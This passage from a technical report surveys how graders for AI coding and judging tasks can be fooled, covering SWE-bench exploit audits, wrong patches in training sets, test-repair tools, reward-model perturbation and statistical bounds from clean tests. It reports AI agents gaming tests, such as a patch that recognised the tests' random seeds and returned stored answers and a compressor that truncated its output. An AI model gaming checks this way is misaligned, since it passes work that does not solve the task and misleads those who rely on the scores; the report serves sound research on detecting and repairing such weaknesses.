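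A patch that differs from the reference may still be valid. One Django issue asked for an empty result when a function receives an empty list of fields. A passing patch did this only for an empty list, while the reference does it for any empty collection. The probe recorded a difference, but the patch did what the issue asked. Rajan read all of Sonnet 4's passing patches and found clear exploits on 8 of the 49 tasks, or 16.3%. Nobody read Sonnet 5.5's 179 differing patches, so the stricter figure for that model is in the last column of the table.

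Rajan also compared the audit with the results of 134 systems submitted to SWE-bench. They passed the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had exploited in its first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of this gap reflects how easy the tasks are to pass, because the gap was almost as large (27.1 points) for the full set of 32 tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 had passed the tests in any way, including with correct fixes. When Rajan pooled the three runs, exploitable tasks still had somewhat higher pass rates than other passable ones (p = 0.014), which is modest evidence that weak tests inflate scores.

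### Wrong patches in training data

The same probes can check patches that a grader has already rewarded. SWE-smith, a public training set, includes 5,016 records of coding agents at work, which its creators kept because the final patch passed the tests. Rajan probed 873 of them:

| Finding | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on an input that the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
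| A model reviewer judges it to be a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

The first model judged only about one in nine of the differing patches to be wrong. A second model, which did not see those verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 patches judged wrong and called another 32 wrong, so the rate could be from 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled these cases. One of the wrong fixes checked for the random seeds that the tests used and returned answers from a table. The same method gave rates of 5.4% for another training set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% for NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

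Careful maintenance does not remove all the gaps. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing SWE-bench Pro before its second version came out in 2026. Sonnet 5.5 still found exploits on 23 of 100 sampled tasks when it attempted each task once with the tests hidden and once with them visible. One task required a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, and the exploit rejected only the two arguments used in the tests.

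### Tests written from the instructions

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to separate wrong patches from valid alternatives while they generate the tests. They point out that the reference does everything the instructions require but also includes its author's arbitrary choices. A test written only from the reference may therefore penalise a patch for making a different but permissible choice, while one written only from the instructions may expect the wrong result.

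TestJack therefore uses both. An AI agent lists the requirements in the instructions, reads the submitted patch and writes tests for requirements that the patch may violate. It keeps a test only if the reference passes and the patch fails. A second agent, which doesn't use the reference, then rejects the test if it requires something the instructions don't. If the instructions only imply a requirement, TestJack may report a defect in the instructions and still count the patch as passing.

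Yao and colleagues applied this to 4,487 passing submissions from frontier models and refuted 1,545 of them, or 34.4%:

| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

The highest rates are on DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon, two benchmarks with new tests written to avoid the weaknesses of older ones. One DeepSWE task required a compressed file to be smaller than another. The tests compared only the lengths, so they passed a patch by Gemini 3.1 Pro that cut off the end of the compressed data and left a file that nothing could open.

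An alternative is to strengthen a suite before anyone submits a patch. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified by generating plausible wrong patches and adding tests that reject them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, and the leading score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. When Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on three of the newer benchmarks, it caught only 9.9% of the submissions that TestJack refuted. That comparison depends on TestJack's verdicts being correct, but it is consistent with the EvalPlus result that tests based on real wrong programs are more useful than tests based on invented ones.

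TestJack's verdicts are open to dispute, because Rajan also audited DeepSWE and found a far smaller share of wrong patches. Of 1,344 passing patches from the five highest-scoring models whose patches were available, Rajan confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%, compared with TestJack's 43.5%. The two audits covered different submissions, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap. In Rajan's audit, 542 of the patches, or 40%, differed from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Rajan kept only the patches that two models independently judged wrong, which left 47. In a stricter review of those, 12 were confirmed as wrong, 20 were judged harmless and 15 remained uncertain.

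The two searches may therefore have found differences at a similar rate but applied different standards for which ones matter. Rajan describes the 12 as a lower bound, and a rule that requires three separate verdicts will miss some wrong patches. TestJack relies on one reviewing agent, which may too often treat a detail as a requirement. A reduced version of TestJack, which reuses each test on every submission for the same task, refuted 1,863 submissions on three benchmarks, but the full version confirmed only 49% of those refutations. Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to vague instructions. People who know the projects would have to label a sample of the disputed patches to show which audit is more accurate.

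### Repairing a suite

When a wrong patch passes a test suite, the natural fix is to add a test that the patch fails. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write such tests and ran them on the reference patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the reference patches, which is the 61.9% reported in Gupta and Joshi's survey. Some of the failing tests imported code from the wrong place, and one expected a function to decode text that it is supposed to encode.

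A language-model judge also assessed whether each test blocked its exploit. Rajan could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the test on both the reference patch and the exploit patch. The judge was right about 31. Of the other tests, 14 failed on the reference and 16 passed on both patches, so those 16 did not block the exploit. The judge rated 7 of 8 exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

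Rajan's own pipeline also had faults. In the runs that discarded tests failing on the reference, a file had changed unnoticed, and 19 of the 20 exploits the model tried to block were not the ones Rajan had verified. A checking script also skipped the parts of a patch that did not apply and ran the tests anyway. Neither fault raised an error, and Rajan found both only by running code to check the results.

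Repairing a test suite works much better when a new test counts only if it passes on the reference solution and fails on the exploit. Under that rule, Rajan later produced tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. Some teams alternate between attacking a test suite and repairing it, in a hacker-fixer loop.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) applied a similar search to 17,861 training tasks. An AI agent wrote plausible wrong patches from the issue alone, and correct patches that worked differently from the reference, and ran them through the grader used in training. The search found that 30.0% of the suites accepted a wrong patch and 17.6% rejected a correct one. One task asked for a fix to a function that inverts black-and-white images. Its test called the function but never checked the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned full reward. Another task asked for a missing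 option in a program's help text. A patch that added the option earned nothing because the test required the function to return the text, while the patch printed it, as the original code did.

The team repaired 4,909 of the 5,351 loose suites, or 91.7%. To test whether the repairs helped training, it trained two copies of a model on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original suites and one with the repaired ones. The copy trained with repaired suites solved 59.1% of its SWE-bench Verified problems after 200 steps, while the other had not exceeded 55.5% by step 350. The copy trained with repaired suites solved more problems at every step the team compared, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because most of the paper's comparisons use one training run per setting.

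### Mutating the output

Some tasks for coding agents produce a data file, a map or a set of fitted parameters. For these tasks, a tester can mutate the reference output instead of the program. Rajan did this for 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific computing. A script scaled the correct outputs, added noise, shuffled rows, replaced numbers with constants or missing values, and cut files short. This produced 780 mutants without using a language model.

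Thirty-five graders accepted no output that was clearly wrong by their own stated precision. Four accepted outputs with errors larger than their stated precision, including a map of magnetic susceptibility with every value multiplied by 1.34. A fifth checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table. The task was to find where certain functions reach their best values, but the grader gave full reward when every location was missing.

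The attacking models had not beaten any of these five graders. Sonnet 5.5 failed with one attempt at each, and an agent with up to an hour per task failed on all 61 tasks it finished, including the tasks for four of these graders. Rajan's explanation is that attackers look for shortcuts, whereas mutation exposes loose tolerances and values that the grader never reads. An agent would have to solve the map task before it could multiply the correct map by 1.34, so doing this saves it no work. But a response with an ordinary scaling error could still earn full reward, just as the answer 10,001 does from the example maths checker. Four of the graders were straightforward to repair, but the map grader needs a specialist to decide how large an error is acceptable.

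*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports a better result for a verifier that its authors had already strengthened. The verifier accepted none of 28,808 invalid outputs, including 9,901 that ignored one of the inputs. In a separate audit of 1,200 cases, some with only harmless format changes, its verdict differed from the expected one in 9. As with Ray's strict graders, the finding of no false acceptances covers only the errors the authors generated.

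### Hidden tests

A simpler defence against programs written to fit the tests is to hide some of the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured how much this helps on 154 hard programming problems. The researchers hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and let coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google read and edit the rest.

Fourteen programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of them contained memorised answers or other cheating, and three used a rule of thumb that worked only for some inputs. The other four were legitimate attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. A grader should reject those four because they do not solve the problem, but a cheating detector should not flag them.

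Hidden tests also missed some faulty programs. Three written by Claude Code passed every visible and hidden test using a rule of thumb that did not solve the general problem. The hidden tests were a random sample of the original suite, so they had the same gaps. They can catch a program that memorised the visible answers, but finding behaviour that the original suite does not cover requires new tests.

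Gabor and colleagues had more success with a language model that read the submitted program. On problems with clear instructions, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the known cases of cheating. But the comparison rests on only 12 confirmed cases, and the researchers mostly reviewed programs that some detector had flagged, so they may have missed others. They also expect cheating to be easier to spot in short contest programs than in large projects, and cite a study in which language-model judges did much worse on SWE-bench.

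## Do these methods work when the grader is a language model?

Developers use language-model judges where no answer key or test suite can settle whether a response is good, as with summaries, essays and conversations. The search methods still apply to judges, but they need changes. Code coverage cannot guide a search, because a judge runs much the same code on every response. The judge may also score the same response differently on a second run. Its specification is often a sentence of prose, such as an instruction to rate how concise a summary is, so the tester must decide how each change to a response should affect the score.

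### Coverage inside a neural network

A neural network consists of small units called neurons, each of which outputs a number for a given input. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, so further tests could still raise coverage. *TensorFuzz* (2018) then brought coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks.

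*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines finer measures that other researchers proposed. One divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another, boundary coverage, counts how many neurons have outputs above or below that range during the tests.

All these measures assume that an input that produces unfamiliar activity is more likely to expose a fault. Researchers questioned this early on, for example in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Most of the early work concerned image classifiers, but *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on language models such as BERT, T5 and Llama 2.

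The researchers started with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and made two altered sets, one with changes that left the model's answer the same and the other with changes that made it wrong. For example, when the model had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing, misspelling "How" as "Htow" made no difference, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reversed the answer. They then added each altered set to the original texts and measured how much coverage rose. On average, the texts that caused errors raised it by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless ones. In models of the same type as GPT and Llama, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 points with the texts that caused errors and 21.6 points with the harmless ones.

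A fuzzer that used these measures would therefore keep harmless typos about as readily as real failures. When Ren and colleagues guided the search with coverage, they found only 3% to 5% more inputs that caused errors. Coverage was better at measuring variety, and ranked more varied sets of texts above less varied ones in 26 of 33 comparisons. The models date from 2018 to 2023 and none was acting as a judge, so newer judges might behave differently. Even if they do, measuring neuron coverage requires access to the model's internals, which a team using a commercial judge does not have.

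### Properties for a noisy score

Property-based testing is easier to adapt, because the tester needs only the judge's scores. A directional relation states which way a score should move after a change. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, give an example for a judge of toxicity. The original text neutrally describes a neighbourhood energy programme, and the altered text adds a sentence that belittles the local residents' association without swearing. The added sentence should not lower the toxicity score, so

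score after ≥ score before − ε

where ε is a noise margin that allows for random variation between runs.

A tester can choose the margin by scoring the same text repeatedly. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a ten-point scale. If the runs are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.71 (0.5 × √2). A margin of two standard deviations, or 1.4 points, then gives a false alarm on about 2% of pairs with the same average toxicity score. Averaging four scores for each text halves the margin to 0.7 points, but requires four times as many runs. A wide margin reduces false alarms, but the test will miss any fault smaller than the margin.

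How an edit should affect the score depends on the criterion. Adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage, meaning how much of the source's important information it includes. Formatting may be irrelevant when judging faithfulness (whether the source supports the summary), but it matters when judging professionalism. Xin faced a similar problem when deciding which forms of answer each maths checker should accept, but documentation was available for those checkers.

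### A fixed set of tests

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, present a tool from the research organisation RAND that applies a fixed list of tests to any judge. A language model paraphrases a response, changes its spacing, makes it longer or shorter, or rewrites it so that the verdict should flip. Another test submits the same response several times without changing it. The team tried the tool on four judges from 2024 and 2025, with about ten responses per test. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected score, averaged over the four:

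| Benchmark | Scores | Unchanged, repeated | Three formatting tests | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE (student essays) | 1 to 6 | 37.5% | 35.0% to 52.5% | 60.0% |
| HarmBench (harmful content) | Mostly yes or no | 68.2% | 50.0% to 61.7% | 71.7% |
| FORTRESS (security risks) | Mostly yes or no | 83.3% | 72.5% to 82.5% | 57.5% |

Dev and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that changes in formatting disturb judges more than changes in wording. The pattern reverses on FORTRESS, and each test has only ten responses, so a single response changes a judge's result by 10 points. The tool also compares each score with the expected score instead of the judge's score for the original. A judge that misgraded the original essay will therefore probably fail the formatting test, even if it ignores formatting completely. The judges did about as badly on unchanged student essays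 as on reformatted ones.

Requiring the exact score is also strict on a six-point scale. In another test, a language model wrote essays to match each score level. The judges gave the intended score only 68% of the time, but their average error was less than half a point, and their scores correlated with the intended ones at 0.90 to 0.96. A noise margin of one point would remove many of these failures.

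### Tests written for each criterion

SANE writes the relations itself. It starts from six behavioural requirements that are the same for every judge:

- monotonicity: the score moves the right way as the text gets better or worse
- subadditivity: a combined text scores no more than the sum of its parts
- repeatability: the same text gets the same score
- robustness: irrelevant changes do not matter
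- dynamic range: the judge uses the whole scale
- calibration: the scores match the actual level of quality

An AI agent reads the judge's instructions, its code and some sample inputs, and works out what the judge must detect. It then writes recipes, each describing a change to a text and the expected effect on the score, and generates test cases from them. For the toxicity judge, the agent decided that the judge must recognise insults without profanity, and wrote the test about the residents' association.

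Each generated test must pass three validity checks. The recipe must fit the judge's purpose, the altered text must contain the change, and the expected effect must apply to that pair of texts. GPT-5.2 makes each check three times, and the majority answer is used. Ludwick and Hsiao sampled ten cases per recipe and counted the recipe as a validated test family if at least six passed all three checks.

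They compared SANE with the Judge Reliability Harness on judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Claude Opus 5 generated the tests for both tools, and nobody edited them:

| Count across the five judges | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes proposed | 133 | 35 |
| Recipes that fit the judge's purpose | 108 | 25 |
| Validated test families | 77 | 21 |
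| Validated families that found a fault | 31 | 10 |
| Validated families if all ten cases must pass | 22 | 14 |
| Of those, families that found a fault | 8 | 7 |

SANE produced 3.7 times as many validated families as the harness because it proposed more recipes. A similar share passed the checks (58% for SANE and 60% for the harness). SANE found faults in all five judges, whereas the harness found none in the judges of professionalism and toxicity. Under the strictest rule, however, SANE's families found faults in only one more case than the harness's (8 versus 7).

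Some of the faults may be noise. Ludwick and Hsiao scored each text only once and counted a family as having found a fault if even one pair broke the relation. If noise broke the relation in 2% of pairs, a family of ten pairs would have an 18% chance of falsely reporting a fault (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Ludwick and Hsiao also didn't compare the validity checks with human judgments, and three votes from the same model will often repeat the same mistake.

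The best evidence for SANE comes from a comparison that does use human labels. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 models as judges of faithfulness, once by their performance on FaithBench (a set of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful) and once by the share of SANE's tests they passed. The rank correlation was 0.852. With the harness's tests instead, it was only 0.100, because good and bad judges passed them at similarly high rates.

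The harness had only 55 valid tests of faithfulness and SANE had 165, so chance may explain part of the difference. The result also covers only one criterion. It suggests that SANE's tests can help a team choose between judges, but it doesn't show that any particular fault SANE reports is real.

### How often an apparent violation is real

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, tested language models on ordinary tasks rather than judging, including rating the sentiment of a text and answering questions about a passage. They collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier research, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, the models' outputs broke the relation being tested in 18% of tests.

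The researchers read 937 of these apparent violations (967 according to another part of the paper) and judged about 62% to be real faults. They sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all violations could be higher or lower. Earlier studies of other language software reported false-alarm rates from 0% to 57%.

*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) attributes the false alarms to the ambiguity of language. The most common cause was a test that changed the text too much or too little. For example, one test misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile and expected the same answer. Other false alarms came from the software that compared the answers. For example, it counted "son" and "successor" as different, although both describe how Charles II was related to Charles I.

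Comparing answers should cause fewer false alarms with judges, because a number or a yes is easy to compare. Cho and colleagues found no errors from comparing answers in a task where the models chose from three fixed labels. The main risk for judges is therefore a badly altered text, which two of SANE's three checks are meant to catch.

Rerunning a test is a good way to detect noise. Cho and colleagues repeated all 99,099 tests that had initially failed until each had run ten times. About 62% failed in most of the runs, including 28% that failed every time, and the other 38% failed in half of the runs or fewer. They conclude that inconsistent outputs are not a major concern, but 38% is a lot if a tester runs each test only once.

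Repeating a test does not remove false alarms. Among the violations checked by hand, 46% of those caused by a badly altered text recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of those caused by real faults. A bad test can fail more consistently than a good one because the altered text stays the same in every run. Someone therefore has to read the altered texts, or at least a sample from each relation.

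The relations also missed most of the models' mistakes. The researchers checked the model's answer to each unaltered text against the dataset's label. The answer was wrong in about 37% of all tests, but only about 10% of all tests had both a wrong answer and a broken relation. In the other 27% or so, the model's answers still satisfied the relation, often because it made a similar mistake on the altered text. Some of the answers counted as wrong were probably acceptable but differed from the dataset's single label.

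### Perturbing reward models

A reward model is a neural network trained to score responses, usually on examples of which responses people prefer. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models with 28 kinds of change, including paraphrases, typos and extra punctuation. Each test used a prompt with a better and a worse response. A typo might justify a slightly lower score, so the researchers usually changed both responses and checked only whether the model still preferred the better one.

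Accuracy fell substantially under many of the changes, sometimes below the 50% expected from guessing. In the benchmark's original maths problems, the correct answer always appeared in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always followed a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%, so some of the original accuracy must have come from recognising the box.

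Wu and colleagues also tried to train a more robust reward model. They paraphrased each response in the training data and penalised the model for scoring the two versions differently:

loss = (score − target)² + 10 × (score − score of paraphrase)²

The results compare this model with one trained in the usual way:

| Task | Fall in accuracy after changes, usual training | Fall, paraphrase training | Accuracy after changes, usual training | Accuracy after changes, paraphrase training |
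|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15.3 points | 7.9 points | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 16.6 points | 8.7 points | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 9.2 points | 5.8 points | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 20.7 points | 15.8 points | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrase training roughly halved the drop in accuracy caused by changing the responses on chat, and it also helped with kinds of change absent from its training data. But it lowered accuracy on unchanged responses by 2 to 6 points. On safety, this loss was larger than the gain in robustness, so the model became less accurate on changed responses too. A smaller drop therefore doesn't by itself show that a grader has improved.

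These tests only check whether a model's scores stay stable after changes that should not matter. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) also tests changes that should affect the scores. It studies process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Rephrasing a solution or changing its length nearly always moved the scores of two such models, Skywork and Qwen, by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

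Real errors affected the two models' scores very differently. When the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8, while Qwen's hardly changed. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, Qwen gave some solutions the lowest possible score but hardly changed its scores for many others. Skywork's penalties for these false assumptions were weaker overall.

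Tiwari and colleagues suggest that such models mainly detect fluent reasoning and do not verify its logic. That would explain the results, but Qwen may have failed on unrelated questions simply because its developers trained it to find the first wrong step, and a correct solution to a different question may not contain one. Either way, a team that tested only whether scores stayed stable under rephrasing would have approved both models.

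### Nearly empty responses

In Gupta and Joshi's survey, judges' average approval rates for nearly empty responses ranged from 6.0% for OpenAI's o1 to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B. Neither a judge's size nor its accuracy on ordinary responses reliably indicates how hard it is to fool. Huang and colleagues found that some judges became more accurate after training on labelled examples but also easier to fool. Judges that wrote out their reasoning accepted meaningless responses much more often than those that gave only a verdict.

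Retraining can greatly reduce the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a retrained judge that accepted such responses only 0.1% of the time, although its developers did not test it as a source of reward. In another study, retraining cut the average number of false acceptances during a model's training from 655 to 42. But when the researchers searched again, they found new inputs that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

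## What can be concluded from a search that finds nothing?

An exploit proves that the grader has a fault, but a search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. For example, the retrained judges looked greatly improved at first, but less so when researchers searched again.

Testers of ordinary software also have to decide what to conclude when a search finds nothing. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer is used to certify medical devices. The certification scheme set no minimum amount of fuzzing and no limit on the remaining risk, so individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience. Statistical calculations can replace part of that judgement, but they rest on assumptions that tests of graders often violate.

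### The logical limit

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) quotes Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 remark that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. The exception is a program with so few possible inputs that a tester can try them all. If an answer checker's references and responses are all whole numbers from 0 to 999, there are only a million pairs to test. But most graders accept any text, so the number of possible inputs is unlimited.

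William Howden proved in 1976 that no general procedure can take any program and its specification and produce a finite set of tests that guarantees correctness. One way to prove this uses the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program M, we can write a small program that takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and returns 1 if M has stopped and 0 otherwise. If the specification requires the small program to always return 0, it is correct only if M never stops. The small program always finishes, so we could run it on any finite set of tests. If a procedure could always produce tests that guaranteed correctness, we could run them to find out whether M ever stops, which no procedure can do for every M.

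Every faulty program fails on at least one input, and testing that input is enough to expose the fault. The difficulty is finding that input. A reference of 10,000 and a response of 10,001 expose the tolerance fault in the example checker, but only if the tester thinks to try an answer that large.

Extrapolating from a few tests is often harder in software than in other engineering fields, because a program's behavior can change abruptly from one input to the next. The example checker rejects 9,999 when the correct answer is 9,998, but accepts 10,000 when the correct answer is 9,999. Böhme cites John Rushby's 1992 comparison with a bridge, which behaves continuously, so tests at a few critical points support predictions about the whole structure.

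A statistical argument only bounds the failure rate among inputs drawn from a given distribution. It does not require continuity, because it implies nothing about any particular untested input.

### The bound from n clean tests

Let p be the probability that a single test reveals a failure. If the tests are independent draws from one input distribution, the probability that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

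(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. Suppose a team gives a checker some wrong responses and it rejects all of them. In training, the checker then grades ten million more wrong responses from the same distribution:

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the false-acceptance rate | False acceptances in ten million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
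| 100 | 2.95% | 295,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 29,900 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

If 10,000 randomly sampled tests find no rewarded mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03% (the 95% upper confidence bound), or about 3,000 rewarded mistakes in 10 million graded outputs. This bound assumes that the graded outputs come from the same distribution as the tests, but that distribution changes when a policy learns from the rewards.

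The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 0.03%, at least 95 out of 100 campaigns of 10,000 tests would find a failure. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this grader's rate is below 0.03%, because that probability also depends on how good the grader was likely to be before anyone tested it.

The 3/n bound applies only when no test fails. With one failure in n tests, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. If an engineer then fixes the fault, the team needs to run 10,000 new tests without a failure to return to 3/n. Rerunning the original 10,000 is not enough, because the engineer chose the fix to make those tests pass.

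The bound also applies only to the input distribution that was tested. Suppose a team draws 10,000 references from 0 to 999 and adds 1 to each to make a wrong response. The example checker rejects every response, which gives a bound of 0.03%. That bound is correct for AIME problems, where the true rate of this error is zero, but it doesn't apply to problems with larger answers.

### Tests that are not independent

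Ten thousand tests can contain much less information than the formula assumes. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2026) gives a small example with real data. Its system uses a language model to turn a benchmark problem into a program that generates new versions of the problem and calculates their answers. A mistake in the program would produce wrong reference answers. Experts with doctorates in scientific and technical subjects solved 209 of the new versions without seeing the code and found no errors.

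If the 209 versions are independent, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1.4%. But they came from 149 original problems, and versions of the same problem share an answer program, so one mistake in that program could make several versions wrong. Counting each original problem once gives a bound of 2.0%. This bound holds however strongly errors within a problem are correlated, because choosing one version of each problem would leave 149 independent tests.

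The correction is small here because no problem contributed more than two versions. It can be far larger in fuzzing. Suppose a team makes 10,000 tests by mutating each of 100 wrong responses 100 times. If the tests are independent, the bound is 0.03%. But if all the mutated copies of a response pass or fail together, the team has only 100 independent tests, and the bound is about 3%. The correct bound is probably somewhere in between, and the team can't work it out from a search that found nothing. For the scientific verifier that accepted none of 28,808 invalid outputs, the formula gives a bound of about 0.01%, but the correct bound may be higher because many of those outputs were similar alterations of the same data.

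Cheng and colleagues conclude that new versions generated from the same sources need no review. At an error rate of 2.0%, 20 of every 1,000 references would be wrong, and whether that is low enough depends on the use. The audit also shows that a bound for one distribution is weak evidence about a different one. The same system can write harder problems, which change the calculation itself, and the experts initially accepted only 75.4% of those (1,733 of 2,299).

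### Including what the team already believes

A Bayesian calculation does give a probability for the failure rate itself. The tester first states which rates are plausible, in the form of a prior distribution, and the clean tests then shift it towards lower rates. Keith Miller and colleagues published a version for tests that reveal no failures in 1992. A convenient prior is the beta distribution, whose two parameters, a and b, act like a failures and b clean tests that the team has already seen. After n clean tests,

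expected failure rate = a ÷ (a + b + n)

Setting a and b to 1 makes every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely beforehand. After 10,000 clean tests, the expected rate is 1 in 10,002, or about 0.01%, and there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.03%. This is practically the same bound as before, but it is now a probability about the rate itself, which is what most people want.

A team with good reason to expect a failure rate of about 1% could set a to 1 and b to 99. After 50 clean tests, this prior gives an expected rate of 0.7%, compared with 1.9% for the first prior. After 10,000 clean tests, the two priors give nearly the same expected rate.

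The prior matters much more if the team wants to claim that its grader has no faults at all. Suppose the team believes beforehand that there is a 10% chance that the grader is perfect. The effect of 10,000 clean tests depends on how often the team thinks a faulty grader would fail:

| Failure rate if the grader is faulty | Probability that it is perfect after 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| Any rate from 0 to 100%, all equally likely | 99.9% |
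| One in a million | 10.1% |

In the first case, the tests would have exposed almost any faulty grader. In the second, they would have missed the fault 99% of the time, so the clean result hardly changes the team's belief. Ten million responses would still trigger such a fault about ten times.

### Very low failure rates

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing alone cannot show the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. A common target for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one system or 340 years for a thousand systems running in parallel.

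A Bayesian calculation leads to the same difficulty. With the prior that makes every rate equally likely,

probability of m more clean tests after n clean tests = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

When a run of tests finds nothing, there is only about an even chance that the next run of the same length will also find nothing. After 10,000 such tests, the probability that the next ten million also find nothing is about 0.1%.

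Answer checkers are much quicker to test than aircraft. If each check takes 10 milliseconds, 30 million tests take three and a half days on one processor. Correct labels are harder to get. A tester can get millions of labelled responses only by constructing them, for example by adding 1 to the reference answer, and these are not a random sample of what a policy writes. If the team samples the policy's own responses instead, people have to label most of them. Many teams can afford a few thousand labels, which are only enough to bound the error rate at about 0.1%.

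### Counting behaviours seen once

The 3/n bound uses only the fact that no test failed. A fuzzer also records what the program did on each input. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, showed how to apply methods from ecology to that record.

An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest cannot collect every species, but can estimate how much the sample has missed. If many species turned up only once, the sample probably missed many others. In Böhme's framework, each test input corresponds to an insect, and the behaviour it triggers corresponds to the insect's species. A behaviour can be a path through the code, a killed mutant, a crash or any other property a tool can record.

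The basic formula is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Turing's:

chance that the next input shows a new behaviour ≈ behaviours seen exactly once ÷ inputs tried

Suppose a team gives an answer checker 10,000 random responses and records which path each one takes:

| Path through the checker | Responses |
|---|---|
| String step accepts | 5,200 |
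| Numerical step accepts | 2,100 |
| No step accepts | 2,041 |
| Symbolic step accepts | 640 |
| Removes a unit before comparing | 14 |
| Converts a percentage | 2 |
| Converts a mixed number | 1 |
| Splits an interval into its endpoints | 1 |
| Reads scientific notation | 1 |

Three paths occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next response takes a new path is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. Any of the 10,000 responses could have come last, and it would then have revealed a new path only if no other response had taken that path, which is true of just three responses.

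Böhme calls this chance of seeing something new the discovery probability. The campaign's residual risk is the chance that the next response exposes an error when none has done so yet. This risk cannot be higher than the discovery probability, because the first response to expose an error would also show a new behaviour.

The 3/n bound is also 0.03% here, but only by coincidence. It is a cautious limit on errors alone, while the Good-Turing figure is a best estimate for new behaviour of any kind. In a long campaign with hundreds of behaviours seen once, the Good-Turing figure is much higher than the 3/n bound, so the bound is more useful to a tester who has independent inputs and can recognise every error. Counting behaviours has the advantage of also showing when code remains unexplored, where an error might otherwise go unnoticed.

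Böhme also gives formulas for planning a campaign. One estimates the total number of behaviours by adding f₁²/(2f₂) to the number seen, where f₁ is the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. In the example, this gives 9 + 3²/(2 × 1) = 13.5 paths, so four or five are probably still missing. Another formula predicts that 10,000 more responses would reveal about two of them and halve the discovery probability to 0.015%. These predictions are rough because the counts are so small. If two paths had been seen twice instead of only one path, the formula would have estimated about two missing paths.

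### When one input covers thousands of blocks

In the example, each response takes exactly one path. Fuzzers usually record blocks of code or branches instead, and one input can execute thousands of them. The Good-Turing formula then estimates how many new blocks or branches the next input will reach, which is not a probability because it can be greater than 1.

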